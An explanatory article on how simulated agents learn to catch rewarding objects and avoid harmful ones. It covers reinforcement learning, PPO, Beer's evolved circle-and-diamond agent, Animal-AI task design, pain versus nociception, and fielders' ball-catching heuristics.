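# How simulated agents learn to catch objects and avoid painful ones

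## Agents, rewards, penalties and what is called pain

A simulated agent is a program that receives observations from an artificial world and chooses actions in it. In one of the simplest such worlds, the agent slides left and right along the floor while objects fall towards it. Some of the objects are worth catching and others do harm. The agent receives a higher score for a catch and a lower one for a harmful hit, and a training procedure adjusts it until its scores are good, without anyone specifying which way it should move. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward by trial and error.

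The agent in Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) has a round body 30 units wide and an eye made of seven rays that together span 30 degrees. Circles and diamonds start up to 50 units to either side of the agent and fall straight down at 3 units per unit of time. The agent, whose top speed is 5 units per unit of time, should be under the circles when they arrive and away from the diamonds. A diamond measures about 42 units from corner to corner, so an agent directly beneath one must travel some 36 units to stand clear of it. That takes a little over seven units of time, in which the diamond drops nearly 22 units, so the agent must start moving before the diamond is closer than that.

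A diamond damages nothing in Beer's world. It counts as harmful only because closeness to it lowers the score.

### The loop and the return

Time in such a world usually advances in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the readings of its seven rays. It then moves left, moves right or stays according to its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions. The simulator advances the world by one step and produces a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. This repeats until the object lands and the episode ends. Most policies are neural networks that output a probability for each action, so the agent does not always make the same move in the same situation. It needs this variety to find out what each move leads to.

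A penalty is a negative contribution to the reward. A designer might give +1 for a catch, −1 for a harmful hit and −0.01 for every step in which the motors run. The simulator passes only the total to the learning algorithm, so a catch and a harmful hit in the same step add up to 0, the same as if neither had happened. The policy network usually receives only the observations, not the reward. The training procedure uses the reward to change the network's weights.

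The agent's task is to maximise reward over time, and the quantity that makes this exact is the discounted return. If $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, the return from that step is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards and penalties count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a catch worth 1 on the tenth step from now contributes $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, to the return. With $\gamma = 0.3$ it contributes about 0.00002, so an agent trained on that return has almost no reason to start moving early.

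### Value and prediction error

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under its present policy. Unlike reward, which is immediate, value reflects what is likely to follow. An object high overhead brings no reward yet, but the state already has a high value if the agent is well placed to catch it.

No one hands the agent these values. A learning algorithm estimates them from experience, and the standard way is to correct each estimate $V$ by means of the next one. The prediction error at step $t$ is

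$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state at that step. The first two terms are the outcome so far: the reward that came, plus the discounted estimate for the state that came with it. The last term is the earlier estimate. The algorithm then moves $V(S_t)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the outcome, by adding $\alpha\delta_t$.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the state "an apple is one step above the body" has a current estimate of 0.2. The apple lands and the reward is +1. The episode ends, so no further value follows. The prediction error is $1 + 0 - 0.2 = 0.8$, and the new estimate is $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. On the next trial, the agent passes through the state "an apple is two steps above the body", which has an estimate of 0. The agent gets no reward at this step, but it moves to the state whose estimate is now 0.6. The error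 is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.6 - 0 = 0.54$, and the estimate rises to 0.27. Over many trials, the value of the catch spreads back in this way to moments when the apple is still far off and the agent has time to move.

A painful hit works the same way with the sign reversed. Suppose a snake is one step above the body and the estimate is 0. When the snake hits, the reward is −1, so the error is −1 and the estimate drops to −0.5. A second hit gives an error of $-1 - (-0.5) = -0.5$ and lowers the estimate to −0.75. The penalty is the same as before, but the estimate changes less because it already included half of the penalty. If the snake then misses, the reward is 0 and the error is +0.75. Some theories of avoidance identify this positive learning signal, which occurs without any positive reward, with relief.

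The apple and the snake come from Bufacchi, Somervail and colleagues, in *Egocentric value maps of the near-body environment*, who trained agents in a small world where an object always moves downwards and contact with the body changes the reward. Their algorithm estimates a separate value $Q$ for each available action in each state, so that "stay" can be worth more than "move left" in the same position:

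$$Q(s_t,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\bigr)$$

This is a rearranged form of the correction from the worked example, with the value of the best action in the next state used as that state's value. The agents learned to reach for apples and move away from snakes. Their action values also formed a field around the body that was strongest where contact was near and weakened with distance. Discounting alone is enough to produce that decline.

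### Actor-critic methods and PPO

A table of values is enough for a small grid. With continuous positions and many joints, most experimenters train two functions together, often as two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values. After the actor runs in the simulator for a period of time, the algorithm combines the rewards with the critic's estimates to compute prediction errors. It uses these errors to calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better things went after the action than the critic had estimated. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage, and corrects the critic on the same data.

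The weak point is the size of the correction. Data from a simulator cost computing time, so one would like to use each batch for several rounds of training, but then the policy can change so far on the strength of one batch that its performance collapses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to prevent this. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it, and let $A_t$ be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

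$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the stated range and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy moved left with probability 0.5 and the move led to a catch. The advantage is positive, and the objective grows as the probability of moving left rises to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2. Beyond that it stays flat, so this batch supplies no incentive to go further. If the move led to a painful hit, the incentive to make it rarer runs out at 0.4. The minimum in the formula matters when a round of training has pushed a probability in the wrong direction. The full term then stays in force, and the training can undo the mistake.

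To test the clip, Schulman and colleagues trained agents on seven simulated robot tasks for a million steps each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39, worse than acting at random, with no limit on the update. One task, which used a two-legged runner called the half cheetah, pulled the second average below zero, so the gap overstates the clip's benefit on a typical task. Other ways of limiting the update also scored lower than the clip, at 0.62 to 0.74. In a separate demonstration, they trained a simulated humanoid to run towards a target whose position kept changing while cubes pelted the humanoid.

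PPO has since become one of the most popular algorithms for learning from a policy's own fresh experience, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). Its appeal is largely practical. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), the clip approximates a trust region, a bound on how far one update may move the policy, with less computation than earlier methods needed to enforce one.

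### Evolutionary search

Beer instead used a genetic algorithm to set the connection strengths, biases, time constants and gain of a network with seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons. The algorithm kept a population of these controllers, varied them at random and favoured those that scored best. Each controller faced 24 falling objects, scoring $1 - |d|$ for a circle and $|d|$ for a diamond, where $d$ is the horizontal distance between agent and object when the two are level, scaled so that a perfect trial scores 1. The search used only the average score over the 24 trials.

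Half of Beer's 14 runs on circles and diamonds produced an agent that scored above 90%. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on the trials used in the search and 97.08% on 10,000 new ones. Its failures cluster in odd places. For example, a diamond that starts exactly overhead always hits it, because the body, network and scene are all symmetrical and nothing makes the agent move to one side.

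Evolutionary search uses much less of the available information than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, an episode of thirty steps yields thirty prediction errors, each tied to a particular moment. Beer's search computed a single score from 24 complete trials and applied it to the whole controller, so a good score rewarded useless movements along with the decisive one. However, evolutionary search needs no value estimates or gradients, and it can work when the agent observes only part of the state of its world. It also tunes networks with complicated internal dynamics, such as Beer's, as readily as simple ones.

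Beer's agent also doesn't learn during its lifetime. Evolution sets its weights, which then stay fixed, and it has no reward input, value estimate or prediction error. If diamonds became worth catching, it would keep avoiding them until someone ran the evolutionary search again. A policy trained with PPO would do the same once its training had stopped. Skilled avoidance therefore doesn't prove that an agent contains anything like a pain signal.

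### Nociception, reflex, pain signal and felt pain

When a person touches a hot stove, several things happen that we don't distinguish in everyday speech. Sensory neurons respond to heat that threatens the tissue, which is called nociception. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* gives as examples some of the neurons in the dorsal root ganglia, beside the spinal cord, and in the trigeminal ganglion, which serves the face. The hand jerks back by reflex, a fast response that requires no deliberation or learning. The person also feels pain and becomes warier of stoves.

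Under the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) definition, only the felt hurt is pain. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage or resembles one that does. In its notes to the definition, IASP (2022) adds that nociception and pain are different phenomena and that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the wording prescribes a connection between pain and tissue damage but also allows cases without one, as when a patient is in pain and the physician finds no damage. Their objection concerns how closely pain and damage are connected, and it does not support treating a sensor reading as pain.

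A simulated agent can have counterparts to the first three events. A contact sensor that reports a force above some danger level is the counterpart of nociception. A fixed rule that pulls the limb away whenever the sensor passes that level is a reflex, and it does not change with experience. The pain signal is a number, computed from contact, force or damage, that marks harm and drives learning. A designer can include it in the reward as a penalty, which changes how the policy acts later. An agent can have some of these parts without the others. Because the simulator computes every collision, a designer can give a reward of −1 for a hit to an agent that has no sense of touch. A designer can also give an agent a sensor and a reflex but no ability to learn. Some penalties are not pain signals. A penalty for running the motors, for example, discourages effort and does not mark harm. The presence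 of a pain signal in the code does not settle whether the agent feels it.

### Why catching and avoiding go together

Catching and avoiding objects pose nearly the same prediction problem. In both, the agent has to use what it perceives now to predict where the object will be relative to its body a moment later, early enough to move. The difference is whether the agent seeks or avoids contact. In *An Action Field Theory of Peripersonal Space*, Bufacchi and Iannetti (2018) based an account of human and animal behaviour on this similarity. Peripersonal space is the region close to the body in which objects evoke stronger responses. Bufacchi and Iannetti argue that these responses reflect how much it matters to act to create or avoid contact, and that they change with tool use, walking and whether the object is good or bad. They also argue that the responses are graded, whereas neuroscientists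 had often described peripersonal space as a zone with an inside and an outside.

The later simulations give the idea some support. Bufacchi and colleagues found that their agents' value fields widened when objects came in faster, as the responses of real neurons do, and that agents started to act at greater distances when more was at stake. They also trained a network only to reach for good objects. Weighted sums of its internal activity could be used to reconstruct, fairly accurately, both the values that a separately trained network assigned to threats and the probability that an object would hit the body within three steps. The network therefore already contained much of what avoidance requires, although it had never been exposed to threats. However, a single network trained on both tasks tended to develop separate clusters of units for catching and avoiding, so the sharing has limits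 even in a very simple world. *Peripersonal Space and Margin of Safety around the Body* (Roncone, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) describes how the humanoid robot iCub learned to associate what it saw approaching with what then touched its artificial skin. This one learned representation could drive both reaching and avoidance.

The two tasks differ in what counts as success. To catch an object, the agent must be in one particular place at one moment, but it can avoid an object by moving left or right and stopping anywhere outside the object's path. A catch also ends in contact, which the simulator can reward immediately, while no event marks the end of a successful dodge.

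## Setting up a task with objects to catch and objects to avoid

Beer's task of circles and diamonds solves the problem of the missing event by scoring every trial when the object draws level with the agent, so a clean dodge is as easy to measure as a catch. Beer built the task in 1996, and the 2003 paper analyzes the best agent it produced. Other researchers have since rebuilt the task with different controllers and different harmful objects, which helps to separate features of the task from features of one particular agent.

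### The body, the eye and the network

The arena is 400 units wide and 275 high, and an object takes about 92 time units to fall the full height. Each of the seven rays measures distance. In the close copy of the task that Johnson, Philippides and Husbands describe in *Active Shape Discrimination with Physical Reservoir Computers*, a ray reaches 220 units, and its reading rises linearly from 0 at that distance to 10 at contact.

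The agent's outermost rays lean only 15 degrees from the vertical, so a circle that starts 50 units to one side goes out of view when it is still about 130 units up, unless the agent has moved towards it by then. An agent that stays still until it has identified the object will therefore often lose sight of it too soon to identify it.

The controller is a continuous-time recurrent neural network, in which each neuron has a state $s_i$ that changes smoothly according to

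$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma\bigl(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\bigr) + I_i$$

Here $I_i$ is the input from a ray, which only the seven sensory neurons receive. The weight $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $\theta_j$ is a bias that makes neuron $j$ easier or harder to activate, and $g_j$ is a gain. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly neuron $i$ responds. With no input from rays or neurons, its state decays to about 37% of its starting level in a time $\tau_i$.

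The sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which connect to one another and to themselves and drive two motor neurons. The agent's velocity is 5 times the difference between the two motor outputs, so it stands still when they are equal. Beer also made the left half of the network a mirror image of the right, which cuts the number of independent connection strengths from 70 to 36 and makes the search easier. However, this symmetry causes a problem when diamonds fall dead centre.

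### Centre, scan, then settle or flee

Whatever is falling, the best agent first centers the object in its view and then sweeps back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent comes to rest. If it is a diamond, the agent begins to turn back at the second reversal, pauses, and then makes a large movement away. Beer suggests that the sweeping exaggerates the difference between the two shapes, which the agent's seven coarse rays would otherwise barely detect because a circle and a diamond produce almost the same readings near the top of the fall.

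The agent's response depends on which rays the object covers. When it covers the central five rays or all seven, inhibition outweighs excitation in the interneurons, the motors balance and the agent stops. A circle drifts into the zone where this happens and stays there. A diamond is wider, and for wide objects the zones in which the network drives the agent away are larger and begin higher up, so the agent leaves before it can settle. The agent sweeps from side to side because its neurons respond slowly. By the time the network has responded to an object on the left, the agent has already passed under it. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants, the overshoot disappeared and the agent became much worse at telling circles from diamonds.

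One of Beer's tests shows that the agent's way of telling circles from diamonds is little like a stored rule about shapes. He held objects still at various heights and let the agent respond. At 75 units up, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond, as the task required. At 50 units, it moved under the diamond and away from the circle. This reversal never matters in a normal trial, because the agent has centred itself under the object or moved away before the object gets that low.

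The diamond that falls dead centre still hits the agent, because the scene is symmetrical and the sensors and motors have no noise that could push the agent to one side. A little random noise or an asymmetric network would remove this failure. With circles, the agent often fails in two wider bands of starting positions, which lie between the positions Beer used to score controllers during evolution.

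### When the agent commits

Beer changed the object's shape in mid-fall to find out when the agent settled on catching or avoiding it. If the agent kept responding as it would to a circle after the circle became a diamond, it had settled on that response before the change.

The agent had no single point of commitment to catching or avoiding. Early on, while it was centring a circle, a switch to a diamond changed the outcome. During the first sweep the agent was mostly committed to catching, then it became open to change again, and it was committed once more at each reversal. This commitment did not hold until the last reversal. The pattern was less regular for diamonds, but their outcome also became stable only when the avoiding movement was nearly complete. Beer concludes that it makes little sense to speak of a decision before the behaviour.

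In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick ran the same test on a separately evolved agent and got a clearer result. The agent responded to the new shape if the switch came early enough, but ignored later switches even with the object in full view. Fitzpatrick then briefly disturbed each of the five interneurons at different times. Disturbing three of them barely affected the outcome. Disturbing either of the other two could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle if it happened within a short window, roughly the same one as in the shape test.

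So one agent wavers and the other has a fairly definite window, although they share the same kind of network and task. Some of the difference may come from the eye, since the outermost rays of Fitzpatrick's agent lean 30 degrees from the vertical instead of 15. But separate runs of evolution also seem to produce quite different solutions. Johnson and colleagues replaced the network with a simulated web of springs and evolved several successful controllers. One inched towards the object until it could tell what it was, another went straight to the object and oscillated around it, and a third swept back and forth much as Beer's agent did. A finding about commitment in one evolved agent is therefore only weak evidence about commitment in another.

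### What the average score hides

Johnson and colleagues cap the distance $d$ in Beer's score at 45 units and divide it by 45 so that it stays between 0 and 1. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo (2017) do the same in *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, which adapts the task for a network of spiking neurons.

The cap keeps avoiding diamonds from outweighing catching circles in the average score. Without it, an agent that got 200 units away from every diamond would score 200/45, or about 4.4, on each diamond trial. It could miss every circle by 45 units, score 0 on those trials, and still average 2.2. An agent that caught every circle perfectly and avoided every diamond by 45 units would average only 1.

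Even with the cap, every agent that ignores shape averages exactly one half over equal numbers of circles and diamonds, however close it gets to the objects. Such an agent ends up at the same distance from a diamond as from a circle with the same starting position, so it scores $1-|d|$ for the circle and $|d|$ for the diamond, which always add up to 1.

| Behaviour | Circles | Diamonds | Average |
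|---|---|---|---|
| Moves under every object | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Flees every object | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Never moves | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Beer's best agent, 1,000 random trials of each shape | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The first three rows follow from the scoring rule if starting positions are spread evenly over 50 units to either side. An agent that catches everything, one that avoids everything and one that does nothing all average 50%, so a score of 50% means the agent doesn't discriminate between the two kinds of object. Measured from that baseline, the 90% mark that half of Beer's runs passed is four fifths of the way to a perfect score.

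The mark is also a loose test of avoidance, because the score measures distance, not contact. An agent 36 units from a diamond's centre is still just touching it, but earns 36/45, or 0.8. An agent that touches every diamond this way and centres every circle perfectly therefore averages 90%. Conversely, Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo's best agent caught every circle and moved away from every harmful object, but scored 97.8%, losing points only because it did not stop at the exact centre of each circle.

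The fourth row shows the benefit of scoring catching and avoidance separately. Beer's agent scored 95.08% on circles and 99.38% on diamonds, so nearly all of its shortfall was in catching. Damage to the network can also affect mainly one ability. When Beer removed one interneuron, catching fell from 95.08% to 88.77%, while avoidance fell from 99.38% to 99.18%. The average of the two fell by only about three points, and that figure alone wouldn't show which ability had suffered. For a mixed task, the useful numbers are the percentage of good objects the agent touches and the percentage of harmful ones, with the average distance as an extra.

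A graded score is still useful during training. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) uses a related task called Block Catch, in which any overlap between block and agent counts as a catch and the score is the share of correct outcomes. This score is easier to interpret, but a controller that misses by one unit does no better than one that misses by twenty, so it gives less information early in the search about which controllers are close to succeeding. A builder can use distance to score controllers during training and still report the final results in terms of contacts.

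Because diamonds are harmful only in the score, swapping the two scoring formulas would have made the same search favor agents that catch diamonds and avoid circles. Beer also evolved the whole controller, whereas other experimenters have evolved only a reward function and let the agent learn from it. Beer's results therefore concern how a body and a small network can tell two things apart in time to act, not how an agent might learn from being hurt.

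### Which cue marks the harmful object

Beer intended the agents to distinguish objects by shape, and in the 1996 paper he speculated that they might be telling smooth objects from pointed ones. Fitzpatrick found that they used width instead. Seen from below, the diamond is 42.4 units wide and the circle only 30. The agent avoided a circle enlarged to 42.4 units and caught a diamond shrunk to 30. Every agent Fitzpatrick evolved on Beer's specification relied on width in some way.

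Beer himself reached the same conclusion about his best agent in 2003. Adding a single corner to the left or right side of a circle made the agent avoid it, while a corner pointing down at the agent made almost no difference. For a range of shapes, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at an average width of about 33 units.

An agent will use whichever difference between the good and harmful objects its sensors detect most easily, which may not be the one the designer intended. Fitzpatrick tried to stop agents from relying on width by making the circles and diamonds equally wide, but the best agent's behavior was only broadly correct and was not robust. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo used a line 30 units long as the harmful object, so it was never wider than the circle, and their search found good controllers. The smallest networks that could do the task had two spiking interneurons.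 A flat line and a circle give different patterns of distance across the rays, which may be easier to detect than the difference between a small diamond and a circle of equal width.

Cues can also unfold over time. Fitzpatrick evolved an agent that caught circles falling straight and moved away from circles that wriggled on the way down. It approached first and waited until the object was close enough for the wriggle to be obvious. In Block Catch, whether a block is good or bad depends on both its size and the direction in which it drifts. The agent has four upward sensors with a blind gap in the middle, so it has to combine readings from different moments. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012), some sensor readings could likewise come from more than one kind of falling block. These designs suit experiments on memory. An obvious cue is better for experiments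 mainly about avoidance, since a collision then points to a problem with avoidance and not with telling the objects apart.

### Animal-AI, a three-dimensional version

Animal-AI is a free, ready-made simulator with a richer world than a falling diamond. First released in 2019, it imitates the laboratory tasks psychologists give to animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes an arena of 40 by 40 units in which the agent collects rewarding objects and avoids punishing ones. The agent is a ball one unit across that looks like a hedgehog, panda or pig. At each step it can push itself forwards or backwards, turn by 6 degrees, do both, or do nothing. It observes through a first-person camera or a fan of rays like Beer's.

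Food comes as coloured spheres that add reward in proportion to their size, and bad spheres subtract reward by the same rule. The environment also has two kinds of harmful region, which the agent can see and pass through. Touching a red "death zone" subtracts 1 from the agent's reward and ends the episode. Inside an orange "hot zone", the agent loses reward ten times as fast as it does from the passage of time alone, but the episode continues.

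Rolling objects are the best way to adapt Beer's task. A builder can start spheres of both kinds rolling in a chosen or random direction, and can freeze the agent for some steps while it watches them approach. Objects can also fall, but the agent's rays fan out horizontally and would miss anything directly overhead.

The colours of the spheres are adjustable. If bad spheres are always red in training, an agent may learn to avoid anything red, and a builder can check for this by changing the colours at test time. Sign boards, which only show a symbol or a grid of pixels, can signal that something good or bad is coming. A builder can use them to present a warning separately from the harm it predicts.

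The current Animal-AI Python package is version 6.2.0, according to its release notes. It downloads build 4.4.0 of the simulator, the first build to allow several agents in one arena. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) describes a variant in which the agent has limbs.

### How often harm comes, and whether it ends the episode

Beer's later imitators gave their agents as many harmful objects as good ones. This balance matters because if one object in ten is harmful and the score is the share of correct outcomes, an agent can get 90% by catching everything.

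When harmful objects are rare, the agent also has less incentive to learn to avoid them. Suppose a catch gives a reward of +1 and a harmful hit gives −1. If one object in ten is harmful, catching everything earns 0.8 per object on average and perfect discrimination earns 0.9, a gain of only 0.1. If half of the objects are harmful, catching everything earns 0 on average and perfect discrimination earns 0.5. Frequency also affects what the agent should do with an object it can't identify. Such an object is still well worth catching when one in ten is harmful, but the expected gain is zero when half are. A policy trained on an even mix may therefore avoid too many unidentified objects where harmful ones are rare. In Animal-AI, a builder can control the mix with a button that releases good or bad spheres with chosen probabilities.

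The task also changes depending on whether harm ends the episode. Suppose an Animal-AI episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The agent loses 0.001 per step anyway, to make it hurry, and 0.01 per step in a hot zone. It loses 0.3 over thirty steps in a hot zone, so if the only route to food worth 1 leads through it, the agent still gains by crossing. A death zone in the same place would end the episode before the agent reached the food. Designers can therefore use hot zones to test whether an agent can weigh harm against gain, and death zones to test whether it can keep out altogether. The choice also affects learning, because an agent that dies early in most episodes rarely sees what lies further on, while one that survives its mistakes gets practice at leaving a harmful place.

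Ending the episode when an agent touches a harmful object can also teach it to seek that object. An agent that never finds food loses a total of 1 over the 1,000 steps. If it instead touches a small bad sphere worth −0.5 at the start, and this ends the episode, it loses only about 0.5. Until the agent learns to find food, touching the sphere early therefore gives a better score than avoiding it, and training will push the agent towards it. The death zone doesn't create this incentive because its penalty equals the loss from waiting out the entire episode. Animal-AI also has bad spheres that do not end the episode, and an option that removes both the time limit and the loss per step.

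The simulator lets the experimenter set a pass mark for each episode's total reward. Like an average, this total can hide harmful contacts. An agent that eats a sphere worth 1 after rolling over a non-fatal bad one worth −0.5 still passes a mark of 0.3 if it is quick enough. Since the program can record position and reward at every step, it is better to count the harmful contacts directly.

### What the test holds back

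Beer's agent did almost as well on random trials as on the 24 used to evolve it, but the random trials changed only the starting position. It generalized much less well to new objects. When Beer tested it on shapes between a circle and a diamond, it avoided most objects wider than about 33 units but often caught those about 40 units wide, which were only a little narrower than the diamonds it avoided almost perfectly.

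His analysis of the agent's movements predicted two more such lapses for diamonds wider than any it had met in evolution, and both appeared. One lay between about 48 and 54 units, and the other began around 59, after which the agent caught gradually more diamonds as their size increased. Over some ranges, a larger harmful object was therefore more likely to hit the agent. Fitzpatrick's agent avoided everything outside a range of roughly 20 to 30 units. Both agents had learned to tell a width of 30 from a width of 42.4, but the scoring trials didn't determine what they would do beyond that. If an agent should avoid large harmful objects as well as small ones, it has to be tested on sizes that training left out.

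Animal-AI was designed from the start to test agents on unfamiliar tasks. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) points out that researchers usually test agents on the situations they trained on, or slight variations, and that success there doesn't necessarily show understanding. The developers therefore withheld a set of 900 tasks, which became the basis of a competition in 2020. Those tasks are now public, so anyone who wants to be sure a test is new to an agent has to create new arrangements. *Articulated Animal AI* separates avoidance tasks from basic food retrieval, in which only food is present. This makes it easier to identify agents that are good at finding food but bad at avoiding harm.

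Voudouris and colleagues ran several agents, including DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of its world and trains inside it, on the 900 tasks and on newer ones. In their January 2025 revision, they still described some of the experiments that Animal-AI makes possible as too difficult for state-of-the-art systems. This judgement applies to the agents of that time and to complex tasks, such as keeping track of hidden objects, so it does not imply that those agents could not avoid a visible red zone.

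## What an agent must perceive to catch a moving object

Objects in Beer's arena fall straight down, so the landing point is directly below the object. The agent can catch a circle by getting underneath it, without knowing how fast it is falling. A ball thrown in an arc is harder to catch because its landing point is not directly below it during flight.

One way to catch such a ball is to predict where it will land from its position and velocity, and go there. Many robot catchers work like this. *Agile Catching with Whole-Body MPC and Blackbox Policy Learning* (2023) describes systems from 2010 and 2011 that choose the catch point, the robot's configuration and the path in a single optimisation. Another way is to move so that some visual quantity stays constant. With the right quantity, the agent meets the ball without working out where it will land.

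### Chapman's result

The best-known quantity of this kind comes from Chapman's *Catching a baseball* (1968). Suppose a ball leaves the ground with horizontal speed $v$ and vertical speed $u$, flies directly towards the catcher and meets no air resistance. With gravitational acceleration $g$, its height after time $t$ is $ut - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. It lands at time $T = 2u/g$, so its height can also be written as $\tfrac{1}{2}g\,t\,(T-t)$.

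Let $\alpha$ be the elevation angle, the angle above the horizontal at which the catcher sees the ball. Its tangent is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the catcher. If the catcher is standing at the landing point, that distance is $v(T-t)$, so

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}g\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)} = \frac{gt}{2v}$$

The remaining flight time cancels, and the tangent grows at a constant rate. With horizontal and vertical speeds of 10 m/s, the ball lands after 2.04 seconds at a distance of about 20.4 metres. Three catchers who stand still would see these values of $\tan\alpha$:

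| Time (s) | Catcher at 15 m | Catcher at 20.4 m | Catcher at 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 1.25 | 1.93 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 1.50 | overhead | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 1.75 | – | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 2.00 | – | 0.98 | 0.08 |

For the catcher at 20.4 metres, the tangent rises by about 0.12 every quarter of a second. At 15 metres, it rises faster and faster until the ball passes overhead, so acceleration means the catcher should run back. At 25 metres, it rises more and more slowly and then falls as the ball drops in front, so deceleration means the catcher should run forward.

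The sign of the acceleration is correct from the start. For a catcher standing at distance $c$ from the launch point and a ball that will land at distance $D$,

$$\frac{d^2\tan\alpha}{dt^2} = \frac{g\,c\,(D-c)}{(c-vt)^3}$$

Until the ball passes the catcher, this is positive when $D$ is greater than $c$ and negative when $D$ is smaller, but its size varies a great deal. At launch it is 0.23 per second squared for the catcher at 15 metres but only −0.07 for the one at 25 metres, so a ball that will fall short is harder to recognise early.

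The rule also works for a catcher who is already running. If the catcher runs at the constant speed needed to meet the ball, the horizontal gap between them closes steadily and $\tan\alpha$ grows at the constant rate $u/c$, where $c$ is the starting distance. A catcher who starts 25 metres away must run forward at about 2.3 m/s and sees $\tan\alpha$ grow by 0.4 per second. The strategy is called optical acceleration cancellation because it keeps the ball's image from accelerating on an imaginary upright screen one unit in front of the eye, where the image's height is $\tan\alpha$. The catcher doesn't need to know the ball's distance, speed or size, or the strength of gravity.

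An agent trying to avoid the ball could use the same signal. If the agent is standing still and the tangent is growing at a constant rate, the ball will hit it.

### Why the rule survives air resistance

Air resistance keeps real balls from following Chapman's parabola. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, cite an estimate that it can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40%. They also point out that Chapman's version requires one particular constant running speed, which the fielder could choose only by knowing where and when the ball will land.

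Their solution is to keep the tangent growing at any constant rate, even if the fielder has to change speed. If the fielder manages this until the ball comes down to eye level, the ball's height is zero but the tangent is still a positive, finite number. Since the tangent is height divided by distance, the distance must also be zero, so the ball has reached the fielder. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path.

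To find out whether people run like this, McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers standing about 45 metres from a bowling machine. The machine fired about 50 balls at each catcher at 45 degrees, and the balls landed up to about 10 metres in front of or behind them. The catchers waited for about half a second, started running and then kept the acceleration of $\tan\alpha$ close to zero. Unless they had only a metre or two to cover, they were still moving when they caught the ball.

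In a second experiment, the machine fired balls at 64 degrees. They landed in a similar place but took about four seconds instead of three. A fielder who knew the landing point could have run there and waited, but this one ran more slowly and arrived at the same time as the ball. McLeod and Dienes noted that although the fielder's strategy didn't show him where the ball would land, he may have known in some other way and not used that knowledge.

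### The gaze heuristic and the linear optical trajectory

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularised a simpler rule, the gaze heuristic, in which the fielder watches the ball and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This works poorly while the ball is still rising. If the catcher at 25 metres started to hold the angle constant half a second after launch, they would have to be 37 metres from the launch point half a second later and then run back to 20.4 metres. McLeod and Dienes rejected the rule for this reason. It makes more sense once the ball is falling.

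Both rules deal only with running forwards and backwards. For balls that also go to one side, a common addition is to keep the ball's compass direction constant. In 1995, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser instead proposed a single rule to control both forward-backward and sideways running, the linear optical trajectory. The fielder runs so that the ball's image moves along a straight line from the point where it first appeared. This keeps $\tan\alpha/\tan\beta$ constant, where $\beta$ is the horizontal angle between the launch point and the ball as the fielder sees them.

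Dogs appear to do something similar. In *How Dogs Navigate to Catch Frisbees* (2004), Shaffer and colleagues fixed small cameras to the heads of two dogs and found that the dogs kept the Frisbee's image moving in a straight line at a nearly constant speed. When the Frisbee changed direction sharply, the dogs established a new line.

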